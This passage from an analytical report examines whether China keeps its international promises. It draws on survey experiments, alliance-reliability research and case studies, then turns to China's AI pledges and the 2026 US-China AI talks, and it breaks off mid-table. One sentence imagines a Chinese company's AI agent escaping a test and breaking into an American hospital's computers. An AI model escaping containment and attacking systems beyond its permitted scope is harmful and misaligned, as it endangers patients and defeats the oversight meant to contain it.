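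Respondents then learned that China had made the crisis public. Each also read about one of three developments: a threatening official statement, a wave of posts on the Chinese internet calling for war, or mass street protests. They then answered the same questions again.

After receiving the news, 43 per cent of respondents raised their estimate of China's resolve and 39 per cent lowered it. Some of these changes may be random, because people often give slightly different answers when asked for a probability twice, and no comparison group answered twice without receiving news. But if foreigners generally believed that public anger made it harder for Beijing to back down, many more respondents should have raised their estimates than lowered them.

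Respondents tended to think that China had become less likely to use force, but also less likely to back down and more likely to impose economic punishment. Street protests convinced people in most countries that China would stand firm, which fits Weiss's argument. But of the three developments, protests did least to persuade them that China would escalate. Australians, New Zealanders and South Koreans seemed to think the protests relieved pressure on the government and so made force less likely.

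Respondents in Vietnam took street protests more seriously than online anger, which they tended to see as a bluff. Asia Society suggests that they know from living under a communist party-state how such governments can manipulate what people say online. Singaporeans were the only respondents who consistently saw Chinese nationalism as a sign of greater resolve.

Chinese anger didn't necessarily make foreigners want to concede, even when it impressed them. Between 60 and 65 per cent gave the same answers as before about how their own government should respond. Nearly 20 per cent became more favourable to sending military reinforcements, and 17 per cent became less so. That gap is small, but Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang also found strong evidence in separate survey experiments that people can be provoked into a tougher stance. They found some signs that honour, vengeance and reputation explain this.

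These results give foreign governments little reason to treat Chinese public opinion as a guarantee that Beijing will keep its word. Different observers interpret that opinion differently, and Beijing can't control who is watching. The experiment also covered only threats. Foreigners who believe that nationalist crowds constrain Beijing would expect those crowds to oppose concessions, so this belief wouldn't make a promise of restraint more credible.

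### Why reputation costs need no domestic audience

A leader whom nobody at home can punish may still keep a promise because breaking it would damage their reputation abroad. After a breach, foreign governments may refuse new agreements, demand stricter terms or prepare for further breaches.

Suppose that breaking a promise would gain a leader 10, and that cooperation with other countries is worth 3 a year to the leader. If foreigners discovered the breach, they would stop cooperating for five years. With a 0.7 chance of discovery, the expected cost is

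0.7 × 5 × 3 = 10.5,

and the leader keeps the promise. The calculation includes no voters, party officials or protesters. Cebul and colleagues describe future benefits of this kind as collateral, which the leader forfeits by breaking the agreement.

Foreign governments can also predict their own response to a broken promise better than they can predict punishment within China. To estimate the chance that the Central Committee would turn on Xi, they have to guess the loyalties of people who hide them. They know far more about whether they would cancel a trade deal themselves. They can also look for breaches with their own satellites and spies, so Chinese censorship hides less from them than from Chinese citizens.

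Excuses may also work less well abroad, as the experiments in Japan mentioned earlier suggest. Kohama, Quek and Tago (2024), in *Managing the Costs of Backing Down*, found that the methods that reduced a leader's losses at home also made the domestic public think the country's reputation had suffered less, but foreigners generally disagreed. A leader who listened only to the home audience might therefore wrongly think the country's reputation had recovered. These experiments concerned retreats from threats, though, and an excuse for breaking a promise might work differently.

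A good record can also make a promise more believable by revealing what a government wants. Cebul and colleagues give the example of Otto von Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it in 1866 and later bound Germany to its neighbours through treaties. They argue that his restraint helped to delay an alliance between France and Russia. This involved a reputation cost only if other governments were reassured because they thought Bismarck valued his reputation. They could instead have concluded that he had no further territorial ambitions.

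Fear of a bad reputation won't always keep a leader to a promise. It matters less if the leader doesn't expect to need foreigners' trust again, or if the promise concerns something more valuable than any future agreement. Foreigners may also come to disregard a broken promise, because old behaviour is a weaker guide to what a government will do next. And they may blame the leader, the country or both. Cebul and colleagues cite research suggesting that a reputation attaches more to the leader when that leader has outsized influence over policy. Xi has such influence and will probably stay in office for years, so he can't count on leaving the consequences to a successor.

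Democracies face the same problem. In 2003, before giving up his nuclear programme, the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, asked Washington for assurances that it would not try to overthrow him, and he got them. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against him, which Cebul and colleagues say arguably broke those assurances. Other governments considering disarmament could take this into account when judging American promises, whatever American voters thought of the intervention.

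### What a broken promise does to China's reputation

In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues tested the effect of China's record on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read a scenario set in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to the Diaoyu Islands. China threatened to pressure American forces in the region if the United States refused, and assured it of peaceful relations if it agreed.

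They also read that in 2020 China had settled a similar dispute by agreeing to divide the Paracel Islands with Vietnam. In one version China had kept that agreement, and in the other it had since pressed Vietnam for more.

Respondents who read that China had kept the agreement rated its new assurance about a third of a point more credible on a five-point scale. They were also about 13 per cent less willing to resist China's demand. China's record did not noticeably affect whether they believed its threat, so a government doesn't seem to need a reputation for breaking agreements for its threats to be believed.

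Cebul and colleagues also varied which side had military superiority in the region. When China had it, respondents believed the threat more and the assurance less. A stronger China may therefore need a better record to make the same promise equally believable.

The experiment can't show how much the broken agreement itself mattered. In the scenario where China pressed Vietnam for more territory, it was more aggressive as well as less reliable, and respondents may have reacted to the aggression.

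In a later experiment, in May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup in the 2030s. Some also read that the buildup departed from an earlier commitment, China's to a peaceful rise or Japan's to military restraint. For each country, the buildup was the same and only the information about the commitment differed, which separated reactions to the broken commitment from reactions to the buildup itself.

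That information lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share of respondents who thought they would believe such commitments fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, belief fell by about 0.16 points, and the share fell by 5 percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference between the two countries was statistically significant. Americans thus seem to judge a rival more harshly than an ally for the same kind of breach.

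This is better evidence about promises of restraint than any from domestic audiences, whose reaction to such breaches disappeared when researchers repeated the American experiment. The commitments were vague and there was no crisis, yet respondents still trusted China less. Breaking a more precise promise might do more damage. But respondents had just read that China had departed from its commitment, whereas in a real dispute Beijing would deny it and many people would never hear of the original promise.

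Losing trust also didn't make respondents much less willing to work with either government. That willingness matters more to a leader deciding whether to break a promise than what foreigners would think of the next one. In the example above, the leader kept the promise because foreigners would otherwise withdraw cooperation worth 15. If they withdrew only a third of it, the expected loss would fall to 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, and the leader would gain by breaking the promise.

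Governments may be less forgiving than the people in these surveys, particularly where their security is at stake. But they often need China's help with trade or a regional crisis even after it breaks a promise, which may make them more forgiving. A government that wants the risk of losing its trust to deter China from breaking a promise can say in advance which forms of cooperation it would end after a breach, but Beijing also has to believe that it would do so.

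## How well autocracies, and China in particular, have kept their promises

Surveys can measure how people think they would react to a broken promise, but only the historical record shows how often governments break their promises. In several large studies, autocracies are less reliable than democracies, although other researchers dispute this. China has kept some promises for decades and broken others within a few years. No senior Chinese official is publicly known to have lost a post over a broken promise.

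### Alliances honoured in war

Alliances are useful for comparing how well governments keep their promises, because they are written down and a war can test them. The results depend heavily on which wars are counted. In 1980 the political scientist Alan Sabrosky found that states had honoured only 27 per cent of alliances when war came. Twenty years later Brett Ashley Leeds and two colleagues read the treaties and counted only the wars that triggered their terms. An ally that has promised help against Russia, for example, does not break that promise by staying out of a war with Turkey. Counted this way, states kept their commitments about 75 per cent of the time.

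In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) tried to explain the other 25 per cent, the cases in which states broke their commitments, using detailed data on alliances between 1816 and 1944. Because alliances take effort to form, leaders who don't intend to honour one will seldom sign it. Leeds therefore expected most breaches to come from governments whose circumstances had changed since they signed or that would lose little by breaking their word. The data supported both expectations. States were more likely to break a commitment after a change in their power or in how they made policy, and autocracies and major powers broke more commitments than other states.

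China is an autocracy and a major power, and it has become much stronger since it made many of its promises. But the data end five years before the Communist Party took power, and they don't show why autocracies broke more promises. Leeds argues that autocracies suffer less for reneging, which fits audience-cost theory, but the study measured what governments did rather than what happened to their leaders afterwards.

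Later counts found lower compliance overall. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003 and found that states honoured only half of their commitments, with a rate of 66 per cent before 1945 and 22 per cent afterwards. The rate also varied with what the state had promised.

| What the state promised | Share honoured in war |
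|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 78% |
| To join an attack | 74% |
| To defend an ally | 41% |
| Not to attack its partner | 37% |

Neutrality and non-aggression pacts, in the first and last rows, are both promises of restraint, but they have the best and worst records. A government that promises neutrality has to stay out of somebody else's war, which it will often want to do anyway, while a non-aggression pact has to hold even when the government wants something its partner has. The 37 per cent probably understates how well non-aggression pacts work, because when a pact prevents a war, researchers have no war to count.

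The low figure after 1945 may also be misleading. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, which uses updated data covering two hundred years, estimates that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war. It too finds lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but attributes the decline to a few closely related cases.

### When a new leader inherits a promise

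A promise often has to outlast the leader who made it. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. They found that autocracies were more likely to end an alliance before its scheduled date when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had. They found no such pattern in democracies.

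This casts doubt on the common view that elections make foreign policy erratic. In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) suggest that the way democracies choose leaders and make policy gives a new government less reason and less opportunity to change course. They found the same pattern in United Nations General Assembly votes and economic sanctions, but not in trade, where new leaders with different supporters tended to change policy in both democracies and autocracies.

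Xi has been in power since 2012, so no successor has yet had to decide whether to keep his promises. A handover to an ally inside the party might leave much the same people in charge. A successor who won a power struggle could owe his position to quite different people and might see little reason to keep Xi's promises.

Foreign governments can try to reduce the risk that China will break a promise by linking the promise to something else Beijing wants. In *Terminating Alliances*, Leeds and Savun (2007) examined alliances formed between pairs of states from 1816 to 1989. They found that leaders abandoned alliances in violation of their terms more often after a shift in power, a change in political institutions or the formation of a new outside alliance. Allowing for such changes, leaders did so less often in democracies and where the alliance was linked to other issues.

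### Unreliable democracies and cooperative autocracies

Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that democracies may be less reliable allies. In a democracy, power passes between shifting majorities, and the voters who would have to fight a war may not be the ones who wanted the alliance. Their statistical analysis found democracies less likely than other states to come to an ally's aid, which contradicts Leeds. Researchers who disagree about when a treaty obliges a state to fight can also disagree about which states break their treaties, and the difference between 27 and 75 per cent shows how much such choices affect the results.

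Geography may partly explain why democracies appear to be more reliable allies. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, point out that democracies cluster in regions that are now peaceful, where nobody calls on their alliances. Suppose that democracies and autocracies each have 100 alliances and break half of those that are called on in a crisis. If 10 of the democratic alliances and 40 of the autocratic ones are called on, democracies will break 5 and autocracies 20, although the two are equally reliable.

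Leeds avoided this error by counting only alliances whose obligations a war had triggered. But Nieman and Gibler also find that allies are more likely to abandon their commitments in dangerous surroundings, and that regimes of different types are equally reliable once the analysis accounts for this. They give the example of France, a democracy that abandoned another democracy, Czechoslovakia, in 1938.

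The evidence is thinner outside alliances. *Democracies and Autocracies in Regional Integration* cites work by Beth Simmons showing that democracies complied less with the rules of the International Monetary Fund than autocracies did. It also cites Karen Remmer's study of the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which found no robust effect of democracy on cooperation. In 2025, Schmid wrote in *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation* that nobody had systematically investigated whether autocracies comply less with international rules. Schmid's conference abstract describes a survey experiment with 2,000 senior bureaucrats in ten countries but reports no results.

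In a 2014 study, Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez compared autocracies using a large dataset of events between governments, coded by computer from news reports for 1990 to 2004. Single-party regimes behaved more cooperatively than personalist ones. The explanation resembles Weeks's, but adds that a ruling party makes abrupt policy changes harder and lets outsiders see slightly more of what happens inside the regime. However, the events include visits, offers and agreements as well as their fulfilment, so the study measures cooperation in general rather than whether autocracies keep their promises. The finding also applies more to China under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao than under Xi Jinping.

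Autocracies may also cooperate because of what they could lose abroad. *Autocracies and the international sources of cooperation* (Mazumder, 2017) found that autocracies were less likely to start militarised disputes as they became more central to the network of trade agreements. China is at the centre of world trade, so its leaders could have strong reasons to keep a promise even if nobody at home would punish them for breaking it.

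### Missile and nuclear exports

In the 1990s the United States pressed China to stop helping other countries acquire missiles and nuclear weapons, and China responded with a series of promises. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. In October 1994 it agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more. In May 1996, after a Chinese company had sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for enriching uranium, China said it would not assist nuclear facilities that were not open to international inspection. In October 1997 it assured the United States in a confidential letter that it would not begin any new nuclear cooperation with Iran.

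China kept the promise about Iran best. It cancelled the sale of a uranium conversion plant, though Iran later built one itself from Chinese designs. It finished two small projects already under way. American officials broadly accepted that China had kept its word, despite suspicions about individual firms.

China's record on its missile promises was worse. In 2000 the United States formally concluded that Chinese organisations had supplied Pakistan with complete M-11 missiles. The 1994 agreement covered missiles of this class, although the deliveries probably took place before it. China then promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and in 2002 it published export controls. The United States still kept sanctioning Chinese companies for selling missile parts and materials to Pakistan and Iran.

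Beijing denied breaking its commitments, saying its leaders had not known about the magnets. The Clinton administration decided it lacked the evidence to show otherwise. Chinese officials also complained that Washington had broken its own promises. In 1982 the United States said it would gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan, but in 1992 it agreed to sell the island 150 F-16 fighters.

Ordinary Chinese people had almost no way to discover a breach. The sales were secret, the press could not investigate arms companies, and the government never published the letter about Iran. Senior officials could have known more, but some of them ran the organisations that profited from the exports. No senior official appears to have lost office over a broken promise.

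The United States, by contrast, used large rewards and penalties. In 1991 and 1993 it restricted exports of satellites and other technology to China because of missile sales, and each time it lifted the restrictions after China gave new assurances. China's promise about Iran helped bring into force an agreement, stalled since 1985, that let American companies sell nuclear reactors to China.

### Commercial cyber theft

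During a state visit to Washington on 25 September 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama announced that "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, so a government could still steal a jet engine design for its air force but not for an airliner. An outsider who discovers such a theft may not be able to tell which purpose it served.

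China had strong reasons to agree. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies, and in the weeks before Xi's visit the Obama administration let it be known that it was preparing sanctions on Chinese firms that had benefited from stolen secrets. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington ahead of him to negotiate.

The evidence of what happened next comes mostly from security companies and American officials. CrowdStrike reported hacking attempts against seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the promise. But in June 2016 FireEye reported that breaches by groups based in China had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye thought public exposure, American pressure and Chinese military reforms had all contributed.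 Xi was then bringing the army's hackers under tighter control, which would have stopped some of them from stealing secrets for private profit. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, also took over more of the work, and its hackers were harder to detect, so the true fall may have been smaller.

By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its 2015 pledge not to conduct or support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. That December American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking dozens of companies in association with the Ministry of State Security's bureau in Tianjin, and several allied governments also criticized China. China's foreign ministry called the charges fabricated and said that China had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets.

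Chinese citizens could read about the promise in state media in 2015. They mainly heard about the alleged breach through their government's denials, because censors blocked many of the foreign news sites that reported the evidence. Readers who distrusted the denials had no independent Chinese investigation to consult.

Despite the accusations, Chen Wenqing, who had run the ministry since 2016, joined the Politburo in 2022 and took charge of the party's work on law enforcement and domestic security. Party leaders either didn't believe that the ministry had broken Xi's promise or didn't hold it against Chen.

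### The Spratly Islands

At a press conference during the same visit, Xi spoke about the Spratly Islands, a group of reefs and islets in the South China Sea that several governments claim. China had recently built seven artificial islands there. Xi said through an interpreter that the construction did not target any country and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization".

The statement was looser than the one on cyber theft. It described an intention and did not define militarisation. It also left out the Paracel Islands farther north, where China placed anti-aircraft missiles a few months later. Some American observers have argued that Xi was proposing mutual restraint and that Washington rejected this by increasing its naval patrols. Many foreign officials nonetheless took his words as a promise.

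China had already completed a military-length runway on one of the artificial islands, and it later finished runways on two others. In December 2016 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, published satellite images showing anti-aircraft guns on all seven islands. American officials said in 2018 that China had installed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three largest. In March 2022 the commander of American forces in the region, Admiral John Aquilino, said that China had fully militarised at least those three.

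Beijing never accepted that this broke Xi's promise. It said that the islands mainly served civilian purposes such as rescue and weather forecasting, that every state may defend its own territory, and that it was the United States that was militarising the sea with its warships. In 2016 the defence ministry compared the weapons to a slingshot that a householder gets ready when someone swaggers up to the front door.

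The defence ministry made that comparison in public, so Chinese citizens could learn that there were weapons on the islands. They were less likely to hear anyone point out that this contradicted what Xi had said in Washington. The government also expected them to like the policy. Xi's report to the 2017 party congress listed progress in building the islands among his achievements. He did not mention missiles, but a leader who feared criticism over the islands would be unlikely to draw attention to them.

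The penalties abroad were light. The United States withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise in 2018. In 2020, when the islands' runways and missile shelters were already complete, it restricted exports to 24 Chinese companies that had helped to build the islands.

### The Phase One purchases

The last of the four commitments was a promise to act, and anyone can check it against public figures. In the Phase One agreement, signed in January 2020 to calm the trade war, China agreed to "ensure" that it would buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at the 2017 rate.

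In its 2020 trade deal with the United States, China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have bought at the 2017 rate. It bought none of the extra $200 billion. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calculated that China imported about 57 per cent of the promised total, which was less than it would have bought at the 2017 rate.

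| Category | Share of the promised total that China bought |
|---|---|
| Agriculture | 83% |
| Manufactured goods | 59% |
| Services | 52% |
| Energy | 37% |

China's commerce ministry said that it had worked to carry out the agreement despite the pandemic, a global recession and disrupted supply chains. This was partly true. The agreement took effect weeks after Wuhan went into lockdown, and the pandemic kept away the Chinese tourists and students who would have done much of the spending on services. Boeing, normally one of the largest American exporters to China, could not deliver its 737 MAX there because regulators had grounded it. The targets were extremely ambitious even without these problems. But if unforeseeable events delayed a party, the agreement allowed for consultations and did not cancel the purchases.

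China was better at keeping promises that suited it. For example, it allowed foreign firms to own financial companies outright, a change its own reformers had long wanted and the government had already begun to plan.

Chinese citizens could check this commitment more easily than the other three. The government published the agreement in Chinese, and its customs service reports imports from the United States every month, so an economist in China could have calculated most of the shortfall without foreign news. Li and Chen's peacekeeping experiment suggests that some people would have disapproved of the shortfall.

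Nobody in power was visibly punished for China's failure to buy all the American goods it had promised to buy. Liu He, the vice-premier who signed the agreement, stayed in office until March 2023 and then retired at 71. Nationalists who resented the agreement had no reason to complain that China was buying too few American soybeans, and reformers who wanted better relations could blame the pandemic. The United States kept its existing tariffs but did not, at the time, add new ones over the missing purchases. In October 2025 the Trump administration opened an investigation into whether China had complied with the agreement.

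### Telling the explanations apart

A government may keep a promise because it never wanted to do what the promise ruled out, or because breaking it would bring foreign retaliation or hurt its leader at home. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned in 1996 that high rates of compliance may show only that governments prefer agreements that require little of them. China cut its tariffs largely as it had promised when it joined the World Trade Organization, but reformers in its government had wanted lower tariffs anyway.

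A kept promise is weak evidence of why China kept it. There are three possible explanations: the promise matched China's interests, the threat of foreign retaliation held China to it, or the threat of punishment at home did. Suppose an observer thinks these equally likely, and that China would keep the promise with a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.8 under each of the others. After seeing China keep it, the observer should give the explanations probabilities of 36, 32 and 32 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent each before.

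An observer learns more when one of the possible causes changes. Suppose the threat of foreign retaliation weakens and China then breaks the promise. If the probability of such a breach is 0.7 under the foreign-retaliation explanation but only 0.2 under each of the other two, the observer should now give the foreign-retaliation explanation a probability of 62 per cent and the punishment-at-home explanation 18 per cent.

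The record on cyber theft comes fairly close to this. China seems to have been most restrained while Washington was threatening sanctions and Beijing wanted good relations. By 2018 relations had deteriorated and the United States was imposing tariffs, partly over the theft of technology, so China had less to lose from a breach. Chinese citizens were no less able to discover a breach than before. But Xi's hold over the party had also tightened, which made it harder for senior officials to punish him, and the reorganisation of China's hackers affected both the early fall in theft and its later revival. The timing supports foreign pressure as the explanation but doesn't rule out a domestic cause.

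The letter about Iran separates the explanations better. Only a public commitment can create an audience cost, and Beijing made this one in private. American officials soon described it to reporters, but the Chinese public had never heard its leaders make the promise and so had little reason to hold them to it. China still kept it for years. The rewards Washington offered, and perhaps Beijing's own doubts about helping Iran, were enough. This shows that China can keep an important promise of restraint without its leaders committing themselves in public. It doesn't prove that elites played no part, because a few senior officials must have known about the letter.

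The most useful evidence of audience costs would be a Chinese leader keeping a public promise when he had much to gain from breaking it, foreigners were unlikely to retaliate strongly, and people at home would notice. The Spratly Islands met the first two conditions and part of the third, and Xi armed the islands anyway. If he expected any punishment at home, it wasn't enough to stop him. But his wording was so loose that he may not have thought he was breaking a promise. A precise commitment to keep missiles off the islands would have been a much better test.

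Phase One shows that Chinese leaders can stay in office after a well-documented failure to keep a promise, but the pandemic gave them an unusually good excuse. It is also weak evidence of how much leaders who keep their promises fear punishment, because of the selection problem that Schultz identified.

These four commitments are among China's most disputed, which is why so much information about them exists. They can't show how often China keeps its word in general, and a list of its routine agreements on aviation, postal services or fisheries would look far better. But governments deciding whether to trust a promise about weapons would learn little from that list, since China seldom has much to gain from breaking a postal agreement.

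## What China has promised about artificial intelligence

China's promises about artificial intelligence are much harder to check than its Phase One purchase commitments, which anyone could compare with customs records. Most commit China only to broad principles or further talks, and some come from companies rather than the government. The evidence for the most far-reaching promise, about keeping humans involved in military decisions, is an American official's account.

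### Bletchley and the nuclear statement

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on the dangers of the most capable AI systems, at Bletchley Park. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, and signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such systems and resolved to "work together in an inclusive manner" on making AI safe. They also agreed to identify shared risks and develop policies to address them, but none promised to build, stop or disclose anything in particular.

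China has not endorsed more demanding texts. It did not join the smaller group of governments that agreed at Bletchley to work with companies on testing new models before release. In May 2024 it took part in the follow-up summit in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement, which called for work on thresholds for severe risks.

Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed in California to start government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

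The two presidents went further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their official summaries. This is a promise of restraint, because it rules out letting a machine decide to launch.

The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the work that leads up to it. An AI system could still interpret radar warnings, choose targets and recommend a response, leaving a leader with a few minutes to approve or reject its advice. Neither government explained how much a human would have to understand or do for the decision to count as under human control. Two months earlier in Seoul, about 60 countries, but not China, had endorsed a blueprint on military AI that also called for human control over actions that inform nuclear decisions.

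### China's own plan for governing AI

China prefers to present its commitments as proposals for the whole world. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the government published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. Under the plan, governments and companies would assess risks, build systems for testing AI, share information about threats and help poorer countries use the technology.

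The plan doesn't say who is responsible for most of these tasks. If China failed to share information about a dangerous model, it could reply that the plan described what the world should do together and set no deadline. The plan therefore helps show what Beijing wants from international negotiations, but it is a poor test of whether China keeps its promises.

Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that autumn. Outsiders can easily see whether China sets it up, and China has good reasons to, since hosting it would bring influence over the rules. But such an organization can exist for years without restricting what its members build.

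### What Chinese companies have promised

The most demanding promise of restraint comes from a company, the Beijing developer Zhipu AI. In May 2024 it was the only Chinese firm among the 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at the Seoul summit. The companies agreed to define levels of risk that they would consider intolerable, and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risk below those levels.

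Each company sets its own thresholds, so a firm that wants to release a risky model can choose lenient ones. Outsiders can at least check whether a firm has published its thresholds. The signatories promised to publish theirs by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and Zhipu missed that deadline.

A larger group of companies made separate commitments in December 2024 through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese body with close links to the industry ministry. The 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. They promised to set up safety teams, try to make their own models misbehave before release, protect training data and be more open about what their systems can do. A company could meet most of these commitments with only a token effort, and none of the signatories promised to hold back a model that failed its tests.

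If a company broke these commitments, the Chinese state would not be in breach, even though it has great power over the companies. Beijing already requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, with a strong emphasis on political content. Because this is domestic regulation, the government could relax it at any time without breaking a promise to anyone abroad.

### The September 2026 summit

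Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to a new round of AI safety talks in Beijing in May. Former American officials thought Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities from such talks, which is a benefit even if they produce no promises.

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The presidents finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. Instead, the White House published its own summary of what they had agreed, the *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the State Council, China's cabinet, published another. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both summaries.

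| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agree on their "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

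The Chinese text doesn't use the term "super intelligence", although the White House said the leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The term is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the two texts cover the same technology. The different dates could have mattered slightly more than the different terms, because a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

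Both texts commit very little. The governments could satisfy the first part by holding one meeting where officials read prepared statements. The second part requires them to set up a channel, but gives no deadline and doesn't define an incident. The two armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). That memorandum is not specifically about AI.

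Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on the talks, said in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not commit either side to testing. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

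In the same speech, Bessent said the governments had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reports that they were still building it. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

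Unless the two sides agreed beforehand on what counts as a serious incident, Washington would struggle to show that China had broken a promise. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's computers. Washington might trace the attack to China and ask why nobody had warned it. Beijing could answer that it had not known, or that one company's mistake was not a serious incident.

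### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and three different accounts of what they agreed about AI emerged within two days.

The official Chinese account is the most general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the two countries.

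Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention guardrails, and since neither leader has defined them, they don't yet forbid anything.

Bessent described something much more substantial on 20 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he calls it one of the main achievements of the trip, but he describes the agreement in three ways:

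- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version is by far the broadest. If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, the third version permits this because a human was involved in launching the operation. The first forbids it because the drones make military decisions with nobody involved. Under the second, the answer would depend on whether each strike counted as a major action.

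Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention an agreement on military AI, although Xi's remark about human control is compatible with one. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the statement on nuclear weapons. Beijing could say Xi had only expressed a general principle if it later used AI in a way that Washington thought he had ruled out.

China's earlier position on autonomous weapons shows how much such definitions can matter. At United Nations talks in 2018, it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But one of its criteria for such a weapon was that it could not be stopped once started. Under that definition, the ban would not cover a weapon that selects and kills people without any human decision if its operators could switch it off.

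Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the military agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, and disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved after the meeting, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

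### Whether the November exchange took place

Both governments had promised another exchange under the AI dialogue, and China's text gave the date as November. On 24 November, Caixin still described it as due that month. Since then, neither government appears to have announced that officials met or to have published any results.

That doesn't prove they broke the promise. Officials could have met discreetly in November, since Beijing had been just as quiet before the first round. On 7 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry to confirm that AI talks would take place within weeks, and its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said only that the two sides were in communication about AI (Phoenix TV, *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？*, 2026). On 24 September the commerce ministry announced that officials had already held their first AI dialogue, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first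 dialogue on AI*, 2026).

The governments could also count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen in November, when they discussed the risks of AI. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. On the loosest reading, the conversation was an exchange of views. But if that was all that happened, there is no sign that it produced the comparison of testing methods Bessent had expected. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could announce a date for the talks or explain what became of them.

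### Comparing the pledges

The table sorts the pledges by the features that affect whether anyone could hold China to them. "Talk" means the parties agreed only to discuss something. The last column is a rough judgement because nobody seems to have measured the coverage systematically.

| Pledge | Who made it | What it requires | How specific | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Coverage in China |
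|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | State | Mostly talk | Low | Hardly, as it requires so little | Modest |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | State | Restraint | Moderate | Very unlikely | One point in a summit summary |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | State | Action, by all countries | Low | Rarely | Prominent |
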